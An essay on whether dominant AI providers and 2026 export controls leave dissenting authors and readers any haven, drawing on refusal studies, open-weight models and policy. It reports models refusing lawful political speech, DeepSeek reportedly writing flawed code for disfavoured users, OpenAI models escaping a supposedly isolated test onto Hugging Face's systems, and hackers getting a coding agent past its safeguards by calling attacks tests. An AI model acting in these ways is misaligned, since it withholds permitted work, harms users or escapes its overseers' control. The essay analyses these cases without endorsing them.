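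Her real difficulty may come after she has put the pamphlet online. A reader who wants to know what people think about military spending asks a chatbot, which describes four positions and leaves hers out, or mentions it as something no expert believes. This makes it harder for the work to get back to its readers, and neither she nor the reader is likely to notice. The omission also brings her no publicity, whereas the public burning of Bayle's *General Criticism* increased its sales.

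An omission matters much less if readers also look elsewhere. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) argues that AI answers are becoming easier to get than alternatives such as libraries, so people are less and less likely to meet views that the models leave out. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about habits, and people still hear about books from friends, teachers and newspapers.

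The first premise is therefore more worrying for finding and judging texts than for writing them. But most of the evidence concerns refusals to write, perhaps because refusals are easy to count. To measure omission, researchers would have to collect existing dissenting works, ask models questions to which those works are relevant, and check how often and how fairly the answers mention them.

### How few providers there are

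In a report from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) cite news stories from the summer of 2025 on the size of two AI companies. The stories reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT had nearly 700 million weekly users, four times as many as a year before, and that the rival company Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers. These figures are over a year old and don't show either company's share of the market.

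The same report cites a Stanford University count of notable AI models produced in 2024. The leading countries were the United States with 40, China with 15 and France with three. Someone who wanted to choose a provider by its government, as an exile once chose a town, would mostly be choosing between two countries.

Users have less choice among AI systems than the number of products suggests. The Oversight Board explains that a single underlying model can run a company's own chatbot, a bank's customer service tool and a small developer's writing app. If the model refuses a certain kind of request, all three products may refuse it too, and their makers may find this hard to override. The Board's researchers accessed ten models from six companies through two cloud services, Google's and Microsoft's.

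Six companies are few, but Servetus's case suggests that disagreement between authorities matters more than their number. The small number of providers in the second premise would therefore do little harm by itself, and the argument depends on the third premise.

### Refusals to criticise governments

The Board wanted to know whether laws against criticising rulers affect the answers models give to people elsewhere. In March 2026 its researchers sent seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job. The last two asked the model to justify violence against an authority or to write a limerick about it.

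The researchers made each request about ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish criticism of the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no laws against such criticism or seldom enforce them. The targets in each place were an office, a named leader, a governing institution and the government as a whole. With five repetitions, this would have produced 14,000 answers, but technical failures reduced the total to 13,524.

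On average, the models refused 14 per cent of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places, with a margin of error from about 3 to 27. The other requests showed no such gap. Models declined to give an opinion 41 per cent of the time for both groups of places and refused more than 90 per cent of requests involving violence.

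All the requests came from an internet address in Australia, where it is legal to insult the King of Thailand. Google's Gemini 3 Pro still refused to write a flyer against him, citing Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy. In 1619 James I needed an ambassador and a network of informants to trouble one English publisher in Leiden, but Gemini's refusal required no action by Thai officials. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* quotes the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, who called the effect "extended censorship by proxy that goes across borders".

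The explanations that came with the refusals were an unreliable guide to what a model prohibits. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused four out of five requests for a flyer against the President of Turkey, and one of its answers included the claim that this applied to any political figure in any country. But it produced the flyer every time the target was Donald Trump or Charles III.

The Board could not establish the cause. The models may have picked up the pattern from the text they were trained on or from later training, or their makers may have been cautious about legal risk. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes another study, published in *Nature* in May, that makes the training text a more plausible cause. When researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy, it answered in English that China is not generally considered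 one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition. The researchers argued that governments which control what people publish in a language also influence models trained on it. They found no evidence that any government had influenced models deliberately.

This is good evidence that restrictions can spread through AI, but it supports the third premise only in part. The refusals followed the laws of five governments, and those laws are not the opinion of any worldwide majority. The models also behaved very differently from one another. The Board gives these refusal rates for flyers and limericks from eight of the ten:

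| Model | Provider | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

Two of the models refused none of these requests, so someone willing to try several could have got every flyer and limerick on the Board's list. Google made one of the two, but its more powerful model refused nearly a third of the requests about restrictive places, so standards differed even within one company.

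DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 Fast also gave different opinions of the Chinese authorities. Each gave 60 yes-or-no answers about them. All of DeepSeek-V3's answers were favourable, compared with about one of Grok 4 Fast's. A reader who consulted both would at least learn that the matter is disputed, but most people probably do not put the same question to two chatbots.

The Board tested the underlying models in English, with the cloud services' content filters off, so the chatbots that people use may behave differently. Companies also replace their models often, and these rates describe the versions available in March 2026.

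### Arguments for unpopular views

Many people outside Saudi Arabia would enjoy a rude limerick about its crown prince, so a better test of the third premise is whether models will argue for positions that many of their users dislike. In August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent 64 lawful but controversial requests to each of eight models. In 24 of them they asked what arguments the holders of some view would give, and in the other 40 they asked for a Facebook post promoting a view. The topics included reparations for slavery, transgender athletes in women's sport, the origin of COVID-19 and whether Russia or Ukraine was responsible for the war between them. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments.

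| Model | Provider | Arguments supplied | Posts written | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Mistral AI (France) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 100% | 58% | 73% |
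| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba (China) | 75% | 40% | 53% |

All six models from outside China supplied the arguments every time. The Chinese models refused some of these requests, always on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs. Models also complied more often than in the think tank's first test, in February 2024. Google's rate rose from 46 to 91 per cent, Anthropic's from 36 to 73 and OpenAI's from 71 to 80, though the later test used more prompts.

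These results count against the third premise, at least as a description of what models refuse. A dissenter could get a fair number of campaign posts from nearly any model, and a reader could get the arguments behind a disputed view. But the reader had to name the view first, and someone who can ask for the case for or against transgender athletes in women's sport already knows that people disagree about it. The test cannot show whether a model would have brought up a view the reader did not know about.

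The researchers also chose topics under active public debate, so most of the views had many supporters, whereas Miguel Servetus had few in 1553. A model might treat an opinion held by a few hundred people quite differently, but these results don't show whether it would.

The companies' written rules were stricter than their models. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba all prohibited misinformation or disinformation without defining it, yet Meta's model wrote 93 per cent of the posts. This leniency resembles the connivance of Dutch magistrates, and a company could end it at any time without changing its rules.

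### Whether the answers are becoming narrower

Peter, Simperl and Devlin come closer to the problem of omission, because their requests let the model choose what to mention. They asked 29 models for the best or most promising solution to the climate crisis, using 64 different wordings 50 times each per model, and collected 92,800 answers.

Their main comparison was between two versions of the same model. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then give it further training, known as post-training, so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. Peter and colleagues compared the two versions in eight families of models. They extracted the key terms from the answers and sorted them into 48 topics. They also measured how varied the terms were:

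spread = average of d(wᵢ, wⱼ) over all pairs of key terms

Here d is the distance in meaning between two terms, as estimated by another language model. If all 50 answers recommend solar panels, the terms are close in meaning and the spread is small. A second calculation estimated whether post-training made each topic more or less likely to appear.

Peter and colleagues report that this convergence affects how well different climate solutions are represented. They also tested a model trained on climate questions and found that a specialised model can preserve a broader range. They cite other recent research in which 27 models gave a narrower set of claims than a basic web search, and in which models from different companies gave similar answers.

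This supports the third premise better than the refusals do. Models can keep recommending the same few things even if their providers have not agreed on a policy and do not know what the majority thinks. But Peter and colleagues acknowledge that narrowing is not always a loss, since post-training is also supposed to remove false and abusive answers. Their method also cannot show whether the topics that became rarer deserved more attention. And asking for the best solution, often in a single sentence, favours the obvious ones, so a reader who asked for ten might get a wider range.

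Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found a more reassuring pattern in computer code. He compared 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and the middle of 2026. Many of these programs include a seed, an arbitrary number that makes their random choices repeatable. Programmers had long favoured 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. After ChatGPT appeared, the habit spread much faster, and by May 2026 about 92 per cent of the programs with a seed used 42. Contestants' code also became more similar in wording, but Burtch found no evidence that they were approaching the problems in more similar ways.

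Burtch thinks only the details converge because contestants choose their own approach to the problem and let the AI fill in details such as the seed. He warns that approaches could converge too if people left those to the AI, and a contest gives them an unusually strong reason to be different.

If he is right, dissenting writers are safer than dissenting readers. The engineer with the pamphlet knows what she wants to argue and needs help only with the wording, which might resemble everyone else's. A reader who asks an open question about military spending leaves the choice of ideas to the model.

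### Whether a shared model shuts ideas out

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when everyone who makes a certain kind of decision relies on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole harvest if every field has the same crop. Critics often worry about hiring. If every employer uses the same program and it rejects an applicant, he may never find work, whereas if employers use different programs, another firm might still hire him.

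Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that this argument is mostly mistaken. Suppose 100 people apply to 90 firms with one vacancy each. If the firms share a ranking and hire in turn, the first takes the top applicant, the second takes the runner-up, and so on, until ten people are left without a job. If each firm has its own ranking, ten people are still left without a job, though they may be different people.

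It also doesn't necessarily make any one person's chances worse. With three applicants, two vacancies and no information about the rankings, a given applicant misses out in two of the six possible shared rankings, or one in three. If the two firms rank separately, she misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also one in three.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result changes if each firm hires everybody who scores above a fixed mark. More people would then be hired if firms used different algorithms, because an applicant would need to reach the mark on only one of them. They reply that this assumes there are more jobs to fill, and that nobody has shown that using different algorithms creates jobs.

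Their argument works less well for ideas. Once an applicant takes a job at one firm, the second firm has to look further down the list, but every provider can present the same idea. Suppose three providers each describe three of ten views on a question. If they share a ranking, they all describe the same three views and omit the other seven. If they rank the views separately, as many as nine could appear.

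Help with writing is closer to the case of the fixed mark, because a provider that helps with one pamphlet need not turn another away. If each of k providers independently refuses a request with probability r, then:

chance that all of them refuse = rᵏ

If ten providers each refuse 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all ten refuse is about 11 per cent. If all ten use the same model and it gives them all the same answer, the chance is 80 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real models are not independent, because they learn from much of the same text. But the example shows why the objection about extra jobs has little force here, since letting one more pamphlet exist does a society almost no harm.

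Readers have limited time, however, which makes a hearing more like a job. Someone who uses one chatbot sees the same three views whether or not other chatbots offer different ones. Variety among providers widens what a whole society hears more than what any one person hears. That may be enough for a dissenting idea to last, since the Socinians survived with a small readership spread across several countries.

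Hedden and Raghavan, who write mainly about hiring, think one objection to monoculture has some force. Several algorithms of equal quality can draw on more information than one, and a single shared algorithm tends to choose familiar candidates instead of trying those about whom less is known. A new or unpopular idea is in the same position as those lesser-known candidates. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that one program could combine many algorithms and perform at least as well as the separate ones, but are unsure whether this is practical.

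They also see an advantage in monoculture, because it is easier to check one algorithm for bias than many. The same applies to bias against ideas. If a researcher found that a universal model always left out pacifism and reported it, the model's owner could correct it for everyone at once. But someone with the power to correct the model would have to want pacifists to be heard, and a majority that disliked them might think the model was working properly.

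### A world government and a group of companies

The worry about having no outside is older than today's AI. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the American economist Bryan Caplan asked what could make a totalitarian government last for ever. In the past, foreign armies and leaders' loss of faith in the system had threatened such governments more than popular revolts had. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and China became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died and their successors lost some of their faith in the system. Freer and richer countries nearby helped to weaken that faith, because both leaders and subjects could compare their lives with those abroad. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so nobody could invade it or escape from it, and no outside example could undermine it. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of such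 a government arising within the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand more.

East Germany fits his argument. The people who crowded into West German embassies in 1989 knew that there was another Germany and roughly how its people lived. The argument about AI providers relies on a similar idea, that people can't be drawn to an alternative they never encounter.

But a group of companies has much less power than Caplan's government. OpenAI cannot imprison a pamphleteer, close a rival's business or stop anyone from emigrating. Even if every provider gave the same answers, people could still visit other countries, read old books and talk to neighbours who disagreed with them. Companies also compete, and one can win customers by answering questions the others refuse, much as Dutch printers made money from books that France had banned. Competition helps dissenters only when enough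 customers want what they have written, or when serving them costs the company very little.

In other ways companies are harder to escape than a state. A ruler's officers had to stop at the border, but a provider's rules usually apply wherever its product is sold, as the Australian requests for flyers showed. Catholics could learn from the Roman Index which books they were missing, whereas a company need not publish any list and may not know what its models leave out.

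Companies also have to obey governments. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy against AI companies that train their models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the policy's premise speculative and contrasts it with the refusals that the Oversight Board had measured. The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) argues that AI output is protected expression, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*.

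An American provider can therefore go to court if officials try to dictate its answers. Nobody could expect such a challenge to succeed under a totalitarian world government. If the courts rejected that argument, a government with most of the leading providers in its territory could make them all take the same position without owning any of them, and unlike the companies, it would have prisons.

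## What could serve as an outside: foreign providers and downloadable models

Even if American courts let officials dictate the output of American models, a dissenter could try a provider that answers to another government, as French writers used printers in Amsterdam, or download a model and run it herself. The argument's fourth premise, that there is nothing usable outside the main providers, is true only if both options fail.

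Foreign providers and downloadable models were both available at the end of 2026, but governments had started to regulate them. In June, the United States cut off foreign access to two of the most powerful American models for more than two weeks. In October, China proposed requiring developers to get a licence before sending their most powerful models abroad.

### Running a model without a provider

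Training a language model produces a huge set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it responds to a request. Most leading American companies keep these numbers secret and let people use the model only over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that other people can then run and adapt the model without continuing to depend on a provider. They usually don't get the training data, so they can't rebuild the model from scratch.

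Once a dissenter has downloaded a model, its developer cannot read her drafts, close her account or replace the model overnight. The model still refuses what its developer trained it to refuse, but users can retrain it, and many share the retrained versions.

The main obstacle is memory. A computer has to hold all the weights at once, and the amount it needs is roughly:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

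Users often round each weight to 4 bits, which saves memory but reduces quality somewhat. A model with 8 billion parameters then takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would need about 1,400 gigabytes. Holding that much would take at least eighteen of Nvidia's H100 processors, which have 80 gigabytes each and are made for data centres.

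An author who wants a model that large has to rent the machines, and the rental company can turn her away. She would also have few countries to choose from. Gomes cites a count of 39 countries with public cloud data centres, 30 of which offer the right kind of processor. Gomes also cites an estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power of this sort. Most authors would settle for running a smaller model on their own computers, using free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio.

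*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments, written between March 2023 and January 2025, from a large Reddit forum about running models at home. Members wanted privacy, a model that would not change without warning, and freedom from the limits companies put on hosted models. They complained that the software was hard to learn and that closed models performed better, especially in languages other than English. The members were enthusiasts, so most people would probably find the difficulties greater and care less about the benefits.

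### How far the open models trail

The most careful recent comparison concerns cyberattack. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, published in July 2026:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a browser component through known flaws (41 tasks) | 0 | 20 on average |
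| Average progress through a simulated break-in of 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The best closed models were clearly ahead, but the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results from them.

That gap is a poor guide to how well the models write. A model that cannot break into a browser may still be able to tidy a paragraph or translate a chapter. An author with a controversial book mainly needs a model that writes fluently and has a tolerable grasp of the subject, and this is much less demanding than the tasks in the table. The gap matters more to readers, because they may prefer whichever model is most capable and never consult the others.

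Chinese developers may find it hard to close the gap by training larger models. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations by October 2026, and attributes this to a shortage of computing power.

### A copy that nobody can recall

A company cannot take back a model once it has published it. Lee and colleagues note that open models have no "undo button". Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that governments cannot recall them either, though he thinks export controls can still be useful if governments apply them at the right stage. The Leiden authorities had the same problem with *Perth Assembly*, but a model is even harder to round up because anyone with a copy can make exact duplicates at almost no cost.

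But a stored model becomes less useful with age, whereas a reader in 1700 could get as much from Spinoza's *Treatise* as a reader in 1670. A model has no information about events after its training, so within a few years it will miss new debates. Its owner can give it recent documents, but she has to find them first. The model's age matters less for writing than for finding texts, since English prose changes slowly. Old models also lose users quickly when better ones appear.

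People with modest resources could make up for some of this. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) built a reranker, a model that sorts search results by how well they match a question. They trained it from scratch on public data, doing most of the work on a handful of processors, and it was competitive with rerankers built on other developers' open weights. They published the data, code and weights, so others can rebuild or update it. A reranker isn't a general chatbot, but it affects which texts a reader sees first, and a small dissenting group could afford to train one.

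### A haven with its own orthodoxy

The most popular downloadable models are Chinese. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Alibaba's Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads by August 2026. On OpenRouter, a platform for software developers, Chinese open-weight models' share of use rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to more than 45 per cent in June 2026. Ordinary chatbot users may behave quite differently, but these figures are good evidence that usable models exist outside the American companies.

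These models have rules of their own. CBS found that Qwen denied that China has forced labour camps for Uyghurs and often refused to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. It also called the banned religious movement Falun Gong a "dangerous cult". A reader can at least tell from a refusal that a subject is sensitive. The denial about the camps is worse, because a reader who knows nothing about Xinjiang could take it as fact.

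Running a model on your own computer doesn't remove its bias, because the bias is in the weights. Hirundo, an Israeli security company, says it tested Qwen on 500 prompts and found censorship or political bias in 89.8 per cent of its answers to the sensitive ones. It then edited the weights and says the figure fell to 2.8 per cent. Hirundo produced both figures itself, so independent testers should check them once it publishes the edited model, as it plans to do. The company calls the new version "Westernized", which suggests users would exchange one set of approved views for another.

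Whether a haven helps a writer depends on the writer's views. Geneva published books for French Calvinists but burned Miguel Servetus. Similarly, the Chinese model Qwen would be a poor choice for a Uyghur exile writing about the camps, who can use an American model instead, but it may help an American who wants to abolish the army. Each gets help from a provider whose government does not care about the subject, just as Catholics and Protestants printed on opposite sides of a frontier.

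Two providers with different orthodoxies therefore protect more dissenters than one, even if neither values free expression. They don't help someone whom both condemn, and they may not protect everyone equally even on neutral tasks. CrowdStrike, another security company, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek to write code. When CrowdStrike said the work was for an adversary of the Chinese government, the code had 50 per cent more security flaws. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in this result because it sells protection against such flaws. If the result is right, though, a Tibetan group that used DeepSeek to build its website could be worse off than if the model had refused.

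A dissenter also has to choose between using a foreign model online and downloading it. If she uses it online, the foreign company can read everything she types. That may worry her less than a domestic company reading it, because her own government would have more trouble getting the records. But the foreign company can change its rules at any time. A downloaded model gives her most of the benefits of living under another jurisdiction without making her depend on the company.

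### What governments restricted in 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Khawam adds that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

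The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return the next day. Few dissenters can have suffered much, since they could use hundreds of other models in the meantime. But the episode showed that a government can cut off a hosted model worldwide in one evening, without notice and without meaning to. By contrast, James I's ambassador spent months pressing the Dutch to stop the Pilgrim Press and only partly succeeded.

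China's proposal followed on 16 October. Its commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, that companies could export only with a licence or not at all. A company would need a licence to export the weights of any model that meets one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten.

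ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first test in October, and that only four met the second, including Kimi K3. The third is much vaguer because the ranking can be for overall performance, safety, training efficiency or how often people use the model, and the draft does not specify which organisations' rankings count.

The effect on a foreign user would depend on how the model reaches her. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the main distinctions:

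| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a connection to servers in China | Outside the controls |
| As weights that are already public | Exempt |
| As a new open-weight release that meets one of the tests | Licence, possibly with automatic approval |
| On a foreign company's servers, if the model meets one of the tests | Licence |

China would thus control the weights but not hosted access. The weights would serve a dissenter abroad better, because a hosted Chinese model comes with Chinese rules and a record of what she typed. Much depends on the automatic approval, which the state-run newspaper Global Times describes as "immediate approval upon filing" in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*. Alex Colville, an analyst quoted by Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect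 open-weight ecosystem*, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice.

The public consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal. But one part has been in force since 16 October and requires exporters to register any transfer of a listed technology before making it. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, warns companies that this duty is already binding but the promised relief for open releases is not yet law. Registration has not stopped exports. DeepSeek and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had completed it for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-linked account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

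The draft may have led companies to release some models sooner. It exempts weights that are public before the rules take effect, so ChinaTalk thinks companies have a reason to publish large models early.

The United States already banned sales to China of its most advanced chips, which are used to train models, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Under a rule in force since 19 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure. That is about 750 H100 chips, according to a calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote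 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

This rule barely affects an individual author, because it applies to companies and she would need about eighteen such chips just to run Kimi K3. It could still affect her later, because it is meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to train their best models, and those companies supply most of the downloadable ones. The Dutch book trade was similarly vulnerable when it relied on French paper.

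American officials also changed what counts as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously said its rules did not cover renting out computing power, since the supplier sends nothing to the customer. In June and November, the department restricted services that people use across a border. But the November rule also formally removed an unenforced control on exporting the weights of advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

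### The case for controls

Seventeenth-century rulers said that forbidden books were dangerous, but governments today have a stronger argument for saying the same of AI models. A pamphlet can cause harm only by persuading someone, who must then find the skill and means to act, whereas a capable AI model can supply the skill and do much of the work.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe a cyberattack campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to hackers backed by the Chinese state. The hackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations by falsely presenting the attacks as tests of defences. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could get more than halfway through a simulated attack on a large company,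 at a cost of about £65 an attempt, whereas the best models eighteen months earlier had made almost no progress.

Anthropic could notice the hackers because they were using a model it hosted. If they had downloaded one, no company would have been watching and nobody could have cut them off. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Someone with the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing requests, and Gomes reports that developers still have no reliable way to prevent this.

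The argument is strongest for biological and chemical weapons. The tests described above do not cover them, and a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people. A government can repeal a mistaken restriction, but no one can recall a published model, so a government that waits for proof of harm may act too late. On this view, officials should act before publication and accept that this will delay some harmless models.

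Some evidence suggests that controls on release would achieve less than this implies. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the attacks so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that OpenAI believed it had isolated, so keeping weights secret does not prevent every accident. Gomes argues that restrictions push people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services. These are good reasons to doubt that export controls are enough by themselves, but they do not show that publishing a model that can reliably break into a hospital's network would be safe.

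### Whether controls can spare opinions

In principle, a government could restrict dangerous uses of AI without restricting opinions. Parts of the Chinese draft would do this by banning exports of AI tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and requiring licences for tools that find security flaws above a certain standard. An author doesn't need either kind of tool to argue about morality.

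The tests for whole models are less precise, because they measure size and rank. A model that meets the 2-trillion-parameter test may be good at hacking, but it is also good at translating poetry, and the licence covers everything it does. This would do little harm to opinions at present, because much smaller models write well enough. The harm would grow if small models became dangerous too, because officials would then have to lower the threshold, eventually to the models people use on their laptops. Opinions can therefore escape the controls only as long as good writing needs much less capability than a serious attack.

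The top-ten test is a more immediate problem. A model can meet it by ranking in the top ten by use, so an ordinary writing model might need a licence simply because it was popular.

Licensing also gives officials discretion. England's Licensing Act required a judgment about a book's opinions. The Chinese draft doesn't require one about a model's, but a ministry that can delay a release could easily take them into account. The draft already covers one communication tool, since it would require licences for some software that translates China's minority languages. Such software would be useful to someone who wants to publish Uyghur writing abroad. ChinaTalk was surprised by this requirement and grouped it with the measures aimed mainly at state security.

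A narrower system would test each powerful model for specific dangerous abilities before release, restrict only the models that had them, publish the criteria and let developers appeal to a court. Officials would still make mistakes, because the ability to find security flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. But they would have much less excuse to consider a model's political output.

Gomes would rather put the safeguards in the chips. Developers could then publish weights widely, while the hardware kept a verifiable record of how people used them. This might keep more models available, but it would again put the author's own computer under an authority's oversight. A chip that reported only unusually large computations would not affect someone drafting an essay, but one that recorded what she was writing would remove the main reason for running the model at home. She would have to trust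 the government not to move from the first design to the second.

### One author in three situations

Suppose a retired nurse writes a book arguing that it is always wrong to have children. The law allows her to publish it, but nearly everyone she knows finds it repellent. Suppose also that every large provider, American or Chinese, has trained its models to refuse to help with such a book and to leave its argument out of their answers. This is harsher than the tests described earlier suggest, since most models argued for unpopular views when asked, but the example assumes it because a haven is most useful to someone whom every authority rejects.

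Two authorities matter in her case, her government and the providers. The table applies the four conditions of a haven.

| Condition | Only hosted models exist | Foreign open-weight models are released | Only stored copies remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is safe | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| The means to publish exist | Partly | Yes | Yes, though they age |
| The authorities hold back | Government yes, providers no | Largely | Yes, for existing copies |
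| The work reaches its readers | Poorly | A little better | Poorly, and worse over time |

If only hosted models exist, the nurse can still write the book herself and pay a printer, but she is at a disadvantage against authors who have help with editing and translation. If she asks a chatbot for help anyway, the provider has a record of her request, which could hurt her if the law changed or the records leaked. Moving from an American provider to a Chinese one would not help her, because in this example both object to the same book, just as Catholics and Protestants both objected to Servetus's work, though she does not face execution as he did.

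Foreign open-weight models solve most of her problems as a writer. The Chinese developer also disapproves of her argument, so the model may refuse to help at first, but she can look for a version that someone else has retrained. The developer cannot watch what she does with the model, and her drafts stay on her own computer. Her government could ban the model, but it would have to find the copies to enforce the ban.

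Her readers are harder to help. Most of them still ask the chatbot that came with their phone, which leaves out her view. Her supporters could use an open-weight model to build a chatbot that describes her view fairly alongside others, but only people who had heard of it would use it.

The last situation might arise if governments stopped all new releases. Copies already downloaded would keep working, and the nurse would notice little change in drafting and translation for years. But her supporters' chatbot would fall further and further behind the hosted ones as a guide to current debate, and her supporters would lose readers who also wanted to know about last week's news. They could slow the decline by collecting recent texts and training a small search model like the one Lin and colleagues built.

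The result changes a good deal if even one large provider has no objection to the book. The nurse could then get help from a hosted model, and some readers would come across her argument without looking for it. Downloaded models would not bring her those readers, however many copies there were, because people have to decide to install them.
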